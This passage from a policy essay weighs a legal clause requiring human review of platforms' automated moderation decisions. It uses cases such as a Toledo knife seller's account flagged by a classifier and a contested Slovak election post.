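The annual test might also show that the reviewers do more harm than good. If the software is very accurate, the harm from reviewers wrongly restoring even a small share of the spam can outweigh the benefit of the mistakes they catch. Even then, the clause would require a reviewer. Legislators could exempt categories in which a platform proves that its software does better alone. However, a small business would then lose its right to human review if the filter deleted its genuine advertisement as spam, and platforms would have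 a reason to define spam broadly.

A craftsman in Toledo sells kitchen knives through a social media account, and a classifier records three breaches of the platform's rule on weapons. Under the clause, a person has to review the case before the platform closes the account. A reviewer who reads Spanish and sees three bread knives can prevent the mistake before the craftsman loses his customers. The clause is most useful for account terminations, because they are serious and far rarer than post deletions.

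Even so, the wording on information is too narrow. It covers "the whole post", but the account may contain 4,000 posts, and the reviewer needs to see the three alleged breaches, any earlier warnings and some indication of what the account is for. The wording on when the review must happen is too strict for emergencies. If a hacker takes over the account and starts defrauding its followers, the platform cannot wait for a reviewer. It would need the power to suspend the account temporarily, with a deadline for the review, because a suspension of several weeks could ruin the business just as a termination could. A 24-hour deadline would require even a small platform to have someone available at weekends.

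Two days before a local election in Slovakia, a user posts that the mayor "buried the hospital money in her garden". The mayor reports the post as a false accusation of theft, and the platform removes it. The user complains that the phrase was a figure of speech about a wasteful building contract.

Two equally competent reviewers could satisfy every condition in the clause and still reach different conclusions, as the two ordinary reviewers of the Pakistani speech did. Specialists may disagree too. If two of them agree on only 70 out of 100 such posts, the other 30 have no accepted answer to test anyone against. Crootof and colleagues see a similar difficulty when a law relies on one person's understanding of a contested idea such as fairness. The platform could at least test for consistency by replacing the mayor's name with her rival's and checking whether reviewers decide differently.

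The other difficulty is that a reviewer who consults a specialist on Slovak politics may not finish before the vote. If the post stays offline in the meantime, the user cannot make the point while it matters. If the platform restores it, voters may believe an accusation that the mayor has no time to rebut. The clause does not specify whether the user or the mayor should bear the consequences of the delay. Smith would want a court to decide whether the post is illegal, but few courts could do that in two days.
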